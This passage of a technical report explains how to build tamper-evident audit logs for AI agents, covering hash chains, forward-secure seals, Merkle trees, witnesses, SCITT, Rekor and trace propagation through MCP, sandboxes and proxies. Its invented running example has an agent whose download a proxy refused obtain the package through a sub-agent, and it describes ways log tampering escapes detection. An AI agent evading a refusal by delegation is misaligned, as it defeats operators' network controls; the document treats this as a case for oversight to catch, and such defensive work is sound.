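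*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the matching fails when, for example, an agent creates a scheduled job that runs an hour later. The system's scheduler starts the job, so the job doesn't descend from the agent's process, and by then the time window has closed. AgentLoupe instead labels each interaction with the model. The label passes to the programs the agent starts, the files they write, and any program that later opens those files. In a test with a scheduled job, AgentLoupe traced the job's network connection back to the interaction that had created the job. In the build run, the label on the downloaded package would pass to the build that used it, provided the download and the build ran on the same machine.

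AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Labels can also spread too widely, since a program that opens a labelled file may have nothing to do with the agent's task. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it links unrelated events or misses related ones. They argue that AgentSight would miss their test cases because of its design, but leave a side-by-side comparison for future work.

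More logs help only if they are independent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) warns that matching records are not enough when the expected policy comes from the component being examined. If the harness copies "allow" from the proxy's reply, the two matching entries count as one observation.

Most teams should start with the harness and the enforcement points, because together they cover the purpose and the decision. A kernel recorder is worth adding when the agent can run arbitrary code, as nearly all coding agents can.

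### Recording before and after the action

If a recorder writes only after an action, a crash during the action leaves no record of the action. The usual remedy is to write an authorisation record beforehand and a result record afterwards that points back to it. Commey's broker does this for every operation it allows, and writes a single decision record for each request it refuses or holds for approval.

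For step 5, the proxy's two records might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "record_id": "proxy-2/5512",
    "written": "before_action",
    "actor": "build-agent",
    "host": "mirror.example.net",
    "verdict": "allow",
    "rule": "build-agent-allowed-hosts",
    "rule_version": 37
  },
  {
    "record_id": "proxy-2/5513",
    "written": "after_action",
    "authorization_record": "proxy-2/5512",
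    "outcome": "failed",
    "reason": "no answer from mirror"
  }
]
```

Sharif's draft requires every record to state its phase, which is before, during or after execution. Decisions to deny an action, refer it to a person or refuse a delegation must be recorded before execution. Systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must also write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work, followed by a result record.

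Sharif added these rules because the previous version of his draft allowed logs written entirely after execution, and he concludes that a denial logged only then doesn't show that the policy was enforced. Faulty software could carry out an action, check the rule too late and then write "denied".

The argument is sound, but the phase field can't prove the order of events, because the recorder fills it in. In the draft's example, a record marked as written before a tool call contains the call's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. To verify the order, a reader needs outside evidence, such as a timestamp from an independent service or an enforcement point that won't act until a separate store has confirmed the record.

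Even a genuine advance denial doesn't prove that the agent failed to get what it requested. The proxy refused the download in step 4, but the package arrived in step 7. The draft's rule for denials also covers only "decision" and "delegation" records, so a harness could log step 4 afterwards as a denied tool call and still conform.

Another problem is that the draft gives the outcome "success" two meanings. In an advance record it means that the system authorised the action, while in a result record it means that the action worked. Someone counting successes would include actions that crashed halfway. A recorder should use "authorised" for the decision and keep "succeeded" for the result.

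### When one of the two records is missing

Suppose the machine crashes during step 7, and the log contains an authorisation for the download but no result. The download may never have started, or it may have finished just before the crash. The log should show the outcome as unknown until someone has looked for the file and checked how much data the proxy forwarded. This matters most before a retry, because although repeating a package download is harmless, retrying a payment could pay the same invoice twice.

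In Sharif's draft, an agent that resumes after a crash must insert an error record documenting the gap. If it never resumes, monitoring software should close the session with the outcome "failure". That outcome describes the whole session, and the last action may still have worked. Restoring the workspace shouldn't remove any of these records. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, the event ledger keeps all attempts and effects even after a rollback.

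A result without an authorisation is more worrying. It shouldn't occur if the system always writes the authorisation before acting. The action may have bypassed the check, or someone may have removed the authorisation. A crash is unlikely to be the cause if both records belong in the same file, because crashes usually destroy the newest entries first. But if the proxy keeps the authorisations and the harness keeps the results, the proxy may have lost data.

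A power cut can also destroy both records while the effect survives on another company's server, because operating systems hold recent writes in memory before they reach the disk. Commey's broker can force every record to disk, but he switched this off for his measurements, so the 4.0 milliseconds don't include the time this takes. He describes the log as evidence against tampering but doesn't promise that final outcomes will survive a crash. However, the broker always forces its list of accepted requests to disk, to stop anyone from reusing an old one. An investigator might use that list to find a request with no audit record.

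When both records are missing, Nian and colleagues suggest that an auditor may need explicit start and end markers for each phase of a run (an approval, for example) to tell whether the phase never happened or was not recorded. They treat the problem as unsolved.

### Stopping or continuing when the log fails

If the disk is full or the connection to the log store breaks, the system must either stop the agent or let it act without a record. Commey's broker blocks the action if it can't write the authorisation. If it can't write the result, it reports an audit failure, because by then it can't undo the action. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to missing information in general. If its checker can't observe the state it needs, it returns "indeterminate" or requests a new authorisation, and neither result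 permits the action.

Stopping lets a log failure bring down the whole system. Anyone who can fill the disk can halt the agent, and Commey's threat model excludes such denial-of-service attacks. His broker also won't append to a damaged log at startup, so a corrupted file could keep an agent offline until somebody repairs it. Sharif's draft has the software preserve the broken chain, flag the break and document the gap if a crash caused it. For high-risk systems, the software must also alert the operator within an hour.

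If the log fails, stopping a coding agent for an hour does little harm, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than a few missing records. The best policy is probably to decide by type of action. The system should finish what is already running, then refuse any new action that changes something outside the workspace, contacts the network, reads sensitive files, spends money or delegates work. Harmless local work can continue, with its records held in a small temporary buffer, until the buffer fills up. If the log had failed at the start of the build run, the agent could still have read the repository and run the tests, but it couldn't have requested the package or passed the download to a sub-agent.

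## Making changes to the log detectable

Even if the recorder correctly logged every step of the build run, anyone who can write to the log file can later alter it, for example by changing the proxy's "deny" in step 4 to "allow". To detect the change, a reader needs to compare the log with something the attacker couldn't also alter. The simplest methods compare records within the file, and the strongest rely on outside parties.

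### Hash chains

The fingerprints, or hashes, that link the records in a chain usually come from SHA-256, a function that turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Sharif's draft computes each link with this formula:

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256( JCS( record(N-1) ) )
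```

JCS (JSON Canonicalization Scheme) is a standard way of writing out JSON so that two programs hash the same bytes for the same record. The first record has no predecessor, so its previous-hash field is empty.

Here are three of the build run's records in a chain. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

```
record 1  previous: none  step 4: proxy denied packages.example.org  hash: 7b1e
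record 2  previous: 7b1e  step 5: mirror did not answer              hash: c405
record 3  previous: c405  step 7: sub-agent downloaded the package   hash: 19fa
```

If someone changes "denied" to "allowed" in record 1, its hash becomes, say, e2d8, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7b1e. A reader who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Record 3 still matches record 2, so the reader can see roughly where the change happened. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 contains the hash of a record that no longer exists. Swapping two records breaks the links in the same way.

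### Why an unsigned chain is easy to forge

The formula is public and involves no secret. After editing record 1, an attacker can put its new hash, e2d8, into record 2, put record 2's new hash into record 3, and continue to the end of the log. The whole chain then verifies. A laptop can do this for a million records within seconds or minutes.

Removing the end of the log takes even less work. Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the only trace of the workaround is gone. An attacker can also edit the last record freely, because no later record contains its hash.

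The start of a chain can also be a weak point. Sharif's draft begins a new chain for each session, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking a link. If the sub-agent had its own session, the main agent's delegation record would still point to it, but nothing would point to the main agent's session. Ruvalcaba uses one chain per agent and derives the first link from the agent's identity, so nobody can pass off one agent's chain as another's. He acknowledges that someone who can rebuild the whole chain can produce a consistent alternative. Ruling this out requires signing the records or the latest hash, or storing that hash externally.

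### Signatures and keys that the recorder destroys

Making a digital signature requires a private key, and checking it requires the matching public key. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft. When they are used, the recorder hashes each record, signs the hash and adds the 64-byte signature to the record. The next link in the chain covers both the record and its signature. An attacker without the private key can alter records and recompute the hashes, but can't sign the altered records.

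Signatures don't reveal that records are missing from the end of a log, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. Sharif's draft therefore asks for a closing record with the number of records and a hash over all the links. If the closing record is missing, someone may have removed the end of the log, but a crash also leaves a session without one, so the reader may not be able to tell the two apart.

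The other problem is key theft. The recorder needs the private key for every signature, so the key is usually on the recorder's machine, where an intruder can find it and sign a new version of the entire log.

In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, as well as Bellare and Yee, worked on a remedy that cryptographers call forward security. The recorder replaces its key after every entry and destroys the old one. *waxseal*, an open-source Python library for agent logs, does this with two formulas:

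```
seal(j)  = HMAC-SHA256( key(j), entry_hash(j) )
key(j+1) = SHA-256( key(j) )
```

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. A verifier keeps a copy of the first key on another machine and can recompute all the later ones from it. If an intruder breaks in when the recorder is about to use key 500, they can compute key 501 and everything after it, but getting key 499 would require reversing SHA-256. The intruder can therefore forge entries from 500 onward but not earlier ones.

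These keys also make it possible to detect entries missing from the end of the log, as when the log stops at entry 480 but the recorder's key has reached number 500. *waxseal*'s verifier checks for this. When designing the verification, its developer considered three 2023 vulnerability reports about a similar sealing feature in systemd-journald, the standard log service on many Linux systems.

All of this depends on the old keys being gone. The developer warns that Python can't reliably erase a key from memory. A backup or machine snapshot may also contain an old key. This is a particular risk for agents because some harnesses restore a snapshot whenever a task goes wrong.

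Forward-secure seals are also a poor way to settle disputes. Whoever has the first key can forge every seal in the log, so if the operator keeps it, the seals don't protect against the operator. If a customer keeps it, the operator can accuse the customer of forgery.

### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a chain of a million, an operator has to hand over all the later records as well, so that the reader can follow the links to the latest hash. At about 500 bytes per record, this could be half a gigabyte. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The recorder hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records, the tree looks like this:

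```
h1 = H(record 1)   h2 = H(record 2)   h3 = H(record 3)   h4 = H(record 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                       h34 = H(h3, h4)
                   root = H(h12, h34)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, an operator supplies the record along with h4 and h12. The reader hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't disclose the other three records. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A million is just under 2<sup>20</sup>, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

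A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a reader saved h12 when the log had two records. When the log has four, the operator supplies h34, and the reader checks that hashing h12 with h34 gives the new root. If someone had altered record 1 in the meantime, hashing the saved h12 with h34 would not give the new root. The reader can do this check without seeing any records.

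Crosby and Wallach described trees of this kind for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Their best-known use is in Certificate Transparency, which puts the certificates that identify websites into public logs so that anyone can spot a suspicious one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the current version, which the IETF still classifies as experimental.

Small details of the construction affect its security. *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, which contains draft text of the same standard, adds a byte with value 0 before each record and a byte with value 1 before each pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without these bytes, someone could present h1 followed by h2 as a single record, because that combined text would hash to h12.

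Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder builds a separate tree for each batch of events and duplicates the last event if the number of events isn't a power of two. A tree over three events therefore has the same root as a tree in which the third event occurs twice. Their standard batch has 100 events, so every batch needs this padding. The sequence number in each record should reveal a duplicate, but in the certificate standard the number of records determines the tree's shape, so the ambiguity doesn't arise.

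The Flight Recorder then links the batches. If M<sub>t</sub> is the root of batch t, the recorder computes

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next value no longer fits. The disadvantage compared with a single large tree is that a reader who wants to check continuity has to go through all the batches in between. For a million events this means 10,000 hashes, or 320 kilobytes, where a consistency proof would need a few dozen hashes at most.

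A Merkle tree is as easy to forge as a hash chain if its root is stored on the same disk as the log. The root is useful because it covers the whole log in 32 bytes, small enough for an operator to send to someone else every minute.

### Write-once storage and anchors

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. That seems right if the people who run the agent don't also administer the storage. The chain is weaker evidence for outsiders, because an operator can write a falsified log to a fresh disk. Some systems only appear to be append-only. *waxseal*'s developer warns against compacted topics in Kafka, a popular message system, because they delete old records.

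An anchor is a hash of the log that the operator deposits with a party or system the operator can't alter. The easiest options are to push the latest hash to a code repository on someone else's server or to send it to a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. Sharif's draft recommends such timestamps at its two highest trust levels.

A timestamp proves that a version of the log existed at a particular time, but not that it was the only version. An operator could keep two logs of the build run, one with step 7 and one without, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever is more convenient. Cryptographers call this a fork or equivocation.

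A witness is an independent party that makes forks harder by receiving the log's root at intervals and checking that the log has only grown since the last time. *Witness* (2025), a software package for running a witness, countersigns a root only if that root extends every root the witness has signed before.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) applies this to logs that must stay private, including agents' logs. The operator keeps the records and sends the witness a signed checkpoint, which contains the number of records, a commitment to all of them (comparable to a root), the same two values for the previous checkpoint, and the time. The witness checks that the "previous" values match the last checkpoint it accepted, then verifies a consistency proof between the two checkpoints. If either check fails, the witness must refuse the new checkpoint and treat the failure as evidence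 that someone changed the log.

If the operator of the build run deleted step 7 after such a checkpoint, no later checkpoint would pass. An auditor who receives only the records from step 4 to step 7 can also verify that none are missing. However, the witness never receives the records themselves, so it can't supply a copy if the operator loses them.

The witness has to be independent. Brian Kuan, who develops the open-source audit package described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, argues that a witness run by an agent vendor proves nothing to that vendor's customers. He is right, though he has a financial interest in the argument because he hopes to fund his work with a hosted witness service.

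Anchors protect a record only once they cover it. If a recorder anchors after every 100 events and the agent produces one event every two seconds, an attacker has up to 200 seconds, plus however long the deposit takes, to change a record without contradicting an anchor. Counting events also works badly for short runs. In the invented run, the refusal in step 4 was record 19, so the run might end before record 100 with nothing anchored. Mih's draft instead requires the operator to declare a limit in seconds, so that a late checkpoint is a warning sign. Anchoring whenever a run ends would also be sensible.

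### What the Flight Recorder's tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They used a synthetic log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
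| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain detected changes at nine of ten positions (90%). It missed the change to the last event because no later event contains that event's hash. The Merkle tree catches this change because the recorder has already stored the event's hash as part of the batch. There were no false alarms.

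These percentages apply to a fairly clumsy attacker. An unsigned chain can't reveal changes once someone has recomputed the later hashes, so the simulated attacker must have left them alone. The Merkle configuration would also fail against an attacker who rebuilt the trees, unless the reader had a root from elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that copies on another machine are needed to detect a missing end of the log after a takeover.

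The fork test used a separate recorder to make a second version of the log, then compared that version's roots with the anchored ones. Different events always produce different roots, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

The overhead is small. The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with plain JSON. The paper says it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. Some events take longer than the median because every hundredth event closes a batch. The slowest 1% took at least 4 milliseconds with Merkle trees and at least 30 milliseconds with the anchor, where most of the time went to signing the blockchain transaction.

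To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers measured how much computation each of 100 transactions used on a test network, then assumed prices for computation and for ether, Ethereum's currency. With one anchor per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Anchoring every 10 events on the layer-2 network would cost $22.95. Fees fluctuate, so these figures are only illustrative, but fees would have to rise enormously before the layer-2 network became unaffordable.

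### Public blockchains compared with witnesses

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain has a unique advantage when two companies are in dispute, because anyone who has the record and its proof can check it without any prior agreement. Suppose one company's agent delegated a task to another company's agent, the task caused damage, and the companies never agreed on an auditor. A signed log would require trust in the operator's key, and a timestamp would require trust in the authority that issued it.

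The paper's tests don't support the word "unique", because the blockchain configuration was the only one with any outside anchor. The paper states that the tests didn't compare it with timestamps or signed digests.

A blockchain also needs more agreement than the comparison suggests. A reader has to know which contract and account belong to the operator, and the operator publishes this separately. An operator with two accounts could anchor two versions of the log and reveal only one account. Witnesses don't solve this either, because a witnessed log may not be the operator's only log, as Mih concedes.

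The two companies also don't have to agree on a witness in advance. After the damage, the second company can check who countersigned the first company's checkpoints and decide whether to trust those witnesses. It has to make a similar decision about a blockchain. Many cheap layer-2 networks depend on a single party to order transactions, although users can bypass that party by submitting transactions through Ethereum.

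Witnesses also have the advantage of checking each checkpoint when it arrives. The Flight Recorder's contract stores each root with a pointer to the previous one and leaves the checking to readers, so a broken link goes unnoticed until someone looks. An operator can also quietly delay its anchors, which the paper lists as a limitation that requires monitoring.

A public blockchain is better at giving everyone the same list of anchors. An operator who wants to show different logs to different people would have to keep the witnesses from comparing checkpoints, or collude with them. This may be feasible with only one witness. Mih recommends consulting several witnesses where collusion is a concern, which adds little overhead because checkpoints are small.

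For most companies, two or three independent witnesses would probably be enough, and the company wouldn't have to pay transaction fees or protect a blockchain account. But such witnesses are hard to find. Kuan describes halo-record's adopters as mostly engineers and researchers trying it out. An individual IETF draft describes agent logs with independently countersigned roots and states that a registry already uses them in production, but this claim comes from the system's own developers. A company that needs an outside anchor today and can't find a suitable witness could reasonably use a blockchain or a timestamp authority.

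### The state of SCITT and Rekor

SCITT, an IETF working group on supply chain transparency, is one of two existing efforts that could supply some of the missing infrastructure. Under its basic design, a company registers a signed statement with a transparency service, which returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the service's log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the overall design, which became a proposed standard in June 2026.

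The other parts are less settled. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the programming interface as awaiting final editing. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had just posted the first version of another, which Mih's checkpoints use.

The page also lists 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. These are proposals by individuals, including Mih's, and the working group has adopted none of them. A company can build on the architecture now, but it would be risky to assume that any particular record format for agents will become the standard.

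Rekor is a public log run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. An operator could sign the latest hash of its own log and register the signature in Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version in October 2025, and Sigstore planned to move users to it gradually. Sigstore has since dropped that plan and will keep version 1 as the public service's default "for the foreseeable future", partly because the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will force another incompatible change. Version 2 runs in production for those who choose it, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one project that uses it by default.

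Version 2 takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches. It no longer supplies signed timestamps, so an operator anchoring an agent's log has to get them from a separate service. Sigstore also replaces its log periodically and gives the new one a new address, so logging software with a hard-coded log address will eventually stop working. Sigstore advises users to save the inclusion proof they receive on upload, because version 2 has no simple way to look one up later.

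Sigstore's *Releases* lists support for witnesses starting with version 2.0.1, released in November 2025. These witnesses check that Rekor itself only grows, but not that an agent's latest hash extends the previous one. Registering hashes in Rekor therefore proves when each version existed but still allows a fork. A reader could find the fork by collecting and comparing all the operator's entries.

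### Which attack each defence detects

The table assumes an attacker who has taken over the recorder's machine and wants to change records from before the takeover.

| Attack | Unsigned chain or tree | Signatures | Forward-secure seals | Write-once storage | Witnesses or public anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, delete or reorder records | Only if the attacker doesn't recompute the hashes | Only if the key is out of reach | Yes | Prevented | Yes, once anchored |
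| Truncate (cut off the end) | No | Only if a closing record should exist | Yes, if the verifier checks the key's position | Prevented | Yes, once anchored |
| Fork | No | Only if both versions surface | Only if both versions surface | No | Yes, if readers compare the same anchors |
| Rewrite everything | No | Only if the key is out of reach | Yes, if the first key is elsewhere | Original survives | Yes, once anchored |
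| Never record the action | No | No | No | No | No |

If the operator holds the keys and chooses the storage, only anchors held by outsiders still make tampering detectable, and only for records that the operator anchored before it had a reason to lie.

### Records written after a takeover

The limit that Schneier and Kelsey described for entries written after a takeover applies to all of these defences, because the intruder also gets the current key and the credentials for sending anchors. If the intruder writes that the proxy allowed a download, the recorder will hash, sign and anchor that record like any other. The anchor is then strong evidence that the record existed at that time, but it doesn't show that the record is true. Mih calls a log of such records "a perfectly witnessed set of false records".

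It can also be hard to tell when the false records begin. An intruder who continues the chain correctly leaves no break at the takeover, and forward-secure seals verify both before and after it. An investigator therefore has to date the takeover from other evidence, such as another machine's network logs, before deciding which records to believe.

A recorder on a separate machine makes this less likely, since an agent that escapes its sandbox would then have to compromise a second system. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the tool gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running the published code. The gateway would be harder to bypass or replace, but someone could still steal the key used to produce the proof or find a route around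 the gateway.

### False tampering alarms

Verification can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log, because a hash covers exact bytes and ordinary software often changes them. *waxseal*'s developer built the library in response to two such incidents. In one, a production system began including more fields in each record's hash but didn't mark which records used the old layout, so every older record failed verification.

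In the other, an August 2026 update to beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally changed its database format. When users went back to the previous version, it would not run because it didn't recognise the new format, and the only way around the error was to switch off the safety checks entirely.

The library solves this by hashing a small header with a fixed layout, which contains the hash of the content. The content can then gain new fields without affecting the chain. Each header also identifies its own layout. If the verifier doesn't recognise the layout, it reports "unverifiable", which has a different exit code from "broken". The distinction is useful, but attackers could exploit it by giving an altered record an unknown layout. An auditor shouldn't accept an unverifiable record until someone has found the software that can check it.

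Converting a record between programs can also change its hash without changing its meaning. For example, a database may store the rule version as 37 and return 37.0, or return the fields in a different order. JCS solves both problems for JSON, and the Flight Recorder uses CBOR, a compact binary format, with fixed encoding rules for the same purpose. With either one, an accented letter that is encoded in two different ways still produces two different hashes.

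Simply joining the fields would let an attacker move text from one field to another unnoticed, because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc". Ruvalcaba prevents this by putting each field's length in front of it, and marks a missing field with a special value so that it differs from an empty one. The safest approach is for the verifier to keep the exact bytes that the recorder hashed and never regenerate them from a database.

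Two processes writing at once can also break a chain. If the main agent's recorder and the sub-agent's recorder read the same latest hash and then each append a record, both records have the same predecessor, which looks like a fork. The usual solution is to send all records through one writer or to lock the log during each append. Sharif's draft gives parallel branches separate sessions instead.

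Clock corrections can also trigger alarms. Sharif's verifier requires that timestamps never go backwards, so a routine correction that sets the clock back half a second could produce what the draft calls a critical integrity error.

Witnesses make some accidents harder to repair. If a disk fails and the operator restores last night's backup, the restored log is shorter than the one in the latest checkpoint. Under Mih's rules, the witness must then refuse all further checkpoints that don't extend the lost version, and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. This is reasonable because the witness can't tell a restored backup from a deliberate deletion. The operator should copy records to a second machine before sending a checkpoint that covers them, so that after a disk failure it can still show that it didn't tamper with the log.

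## Linking records across frameworks, sandboxes and agents

Even if every log from the build run is intact, an investigator has to show that a line in the proxy's log and a line in the harness's log describe the same download. Matching them by time works if only one agent is running, but a proxy that serves fifty agents may handle several package requests in the same second. The usual solution is a correlation identifier, a value that several systems copy into their records of the same work so that investigators can join them later.

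### Nine identifiers

Logs often use one field, such as "request ID", for several different things. The table separates them, using invented and shortened values for step 4.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Who assigns it | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | The task that a person set | The application | req-2081 |
| Session | One run of one agent | The harness | run-7731 |
| Trace | All the work that tracing tools group together | The first component with tracing | 8a3c |
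| Span | One timed operation within a trace | The component that performs it | 5e11 |
| Tool call | One request by the model to use a tool | The model's provider or the harness | call-19 |
| Policy decision | One evaluation of a rule | The proxy | proxy-2/5509 |
| Sandbox instance | One running sandbox | The program that launches sandboxes | sbx-a |
| Process | One running program | The kernel | 48213 |
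| Credential | The token or key that a program presents | An identity service | cred-61 |

These identifiers don't match one to one. The user's request in the build run leads to two sessions, because the sub-agent has its own. One tool call can start dozens of processes and trigger several policy decisions, and a sandbox may be reused for later runs. With only a session ID, an investigator could tell that steps 4 and 5 belong together, but not which of two simultaneous downloads the proxy refused.

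### The Trace Context header

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard format for passing trace and span identifiers between web services. Each request carries a header like this one:

```
traceparent: 00-8a3c60f7d168f8f2bd4e1f0a6c9b2e57-5e1107a94c2fd830-01
```

The header has four parts, separated by hyphens:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace ID, which stays the same in every request that belongs to the same work.
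- The next 16 characters are the parent ID, which identifies the caller's current span. Each component that does tracing replaces it with its own span ID before it calls the next component.
- The last two characters are flags. This version defines only one, "sampled", which indicates that the caller may have recorded trace data.

A reader can use the changing parent IDs to rebuild the tree of calls. If a tool server receives the header above and then calls a database from its own span b702, the database's log will list b702 as the parent, and the server's log will list 5e11 as the parent of b702.

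A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries of product-specific tracing data. The standard forbids personal information in both headers, so the link to the responsible person has to stay in the audit record.

If the trace context header is missing or malformed, the next component starts a new trace without raising an error. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes this behaviour in Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services. Dapr also uses a differently named header for gRPC, a common alternative to plain web requests, so the identifier can be lost when a request passes from one protocol to the other. This leaves two traces that each look complete but contain no reference to each other.

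### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Trace Context supplies identifiers but no vocabulary for what an agent did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats most tracing tools accept, is developing one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for running an agent and refers to an `execute_tool` span for a tool call. The field `gen_ai.agent.id` identifies the agent and `gen_ai.conversation.id` the session. The middle of the build run would look like this:

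```
invoke_agent build-agent              run-7731
  execute_tool shell                  step 4: refused download
  execute_tool shell                  step 5: mirror down
  execute_tool shell                  step 6: blocked write
  invoke_agent download-agent         run-7732
    execute_tool shell                step 7: download
```

The conventions are still unstable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, that they still have "Development" status, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the model provider field, and version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. A search for an old field name will miss newer records without warning.

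OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep producing its old field names until an operator opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same thing under different names. An audit log should define its own fixed fields and copy the trace and span IDs into them.

The agent conventions also have no fields for an approval, a policy decision or a sandbox. When Shah and Kathrotia ran their planted-fault test on OpenTelemetry-style spans, the checks caught 23.3% of the faulty runs, raised false alarms on 35.0% of the harmless ones, and found the step that caused the fault in 10.8% of cases. The false alarms occurred because the spans lacked approval records. Kekatos and colleagues ran into the same problem in stored runs.

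### From the harness to a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to separate tool servers. Some of these servers run on the same machine and exchange messages without any web headers, so MCP puts the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. If the shell tool in step 4 ran on an MCP server, a shortened version of the request would be:

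```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "shell",
    "arguments": {"command": "curl -O https://packages.example.org/..."},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-8a3c60f7d168f8f2bd4e1f0a6c9b2e57-5e1107a94c2fd830-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, documents this convention for the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which carries extra values that an application chooses. MCP normally calls for prefixes on the names in `_meta` but exempts these three. According to the MCP proposal behind the change, a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break traces.

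The convention fixes the format but doesn't ensure that anyone sends the identifier. For example, MCP's Ruby library passes the keys along but doesn't add OpenTelemetry itself, according to *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*. If the harness developers don't add tracing code, the server receives no identifier.

A gateway between the harness and the server can also fail to log the trace ID. The website Agentpedia notes that the July version requires two web headers with the method and tool name, which let a gateway route a request without reading the message. Such a gateway won't log the trace ID, because it is in the message. A related proposal would copy values from `_meta` into web headers. Until software supports that, either the gateway has to read the message or the harness has to send the trace ID in a header as well.

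As a fallback, both sides can log the MCP request ID (42 in the example). They also need to log which client sent it, because clients choose their own IDs and two agents may both send a request 42. This doesn't work for notifications (one-way messages), because Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids IDs on them.

### From the harness into the sandbox

The harness can pass the trace ID into the sandbox in an environment variable, a named setting that programs pass on to the programs they start. It can't use a header, as it would for a web request, because starting a program doesn't involve one. The variable helps only if a program is written to use it. An ordinary `curl` command ignores it, and any script can delete or change it.

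Process numbers alone are unreliable for linking records. The kernel reuses them after a program ends, and a program in a container usually has a different number there than on the host. A usable process identifier combines the process number on the host with the machine's identity and the process's start time. Even that may not identify the tool call, because many harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session, so every command has the same parent process.

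On Linux, the program that launches the sandbox can put each tool call in its own control group, a named set of processes that new child processes join automatically and that an ordinary program can't leave. The launcher writes one record that links the tool call, the sandbox and the group, and the kernel recorder adds the group to each event. In step 6, an investigator could then follow the blocked write from the copying program to the `make install` call that started it. A job that the system's scheduler starts later falls outside the group, a gap that AgentLoupe's labels address.

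### From the sandbox to the network proxy

The identifier is even harder to pass on to the proxy. The package's address begins with `https`, so `curl` first requests a connection to the host through the proxy, then sends its other headers encrypted over that connection. In step 4 the proxy refused to open the connection, so `curl` would not have sent a `traceparent` header even if the agent had added one to the command.

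The operator can solve this outside the sandbox by having the launcher give each sandbox its own network address or proxy port and record the assignment. The proxy can then identify each sandbox by the address or port its connection uses. If several sandboxes share one outgoing address, the proxy must receive their traffic before it merges.

That identifies the sandbox but not the tool call. To identify the tool call, the proxy also has to log each connection's source port, which the kernel's log records along with the process and its control group. Ports are reused too, so the two logs have to be matched on time as well as port.

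### From one agent to another

If one harness runs both agents, it creates both sessions and can link them in both directions. The delegation record should contain the sub-agent's session ID, and the sub-agent's first record should contain the delegation record's ID. An investigator can then trace the suspicious download back to the original task, or the task forward to the download.

Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, recommends that the calling agent produce the `invoke_agent` tracing span and that each sub-agent use its own name in the spans it produces. Readers can then see the handover as a separate event and tell which agent did what.

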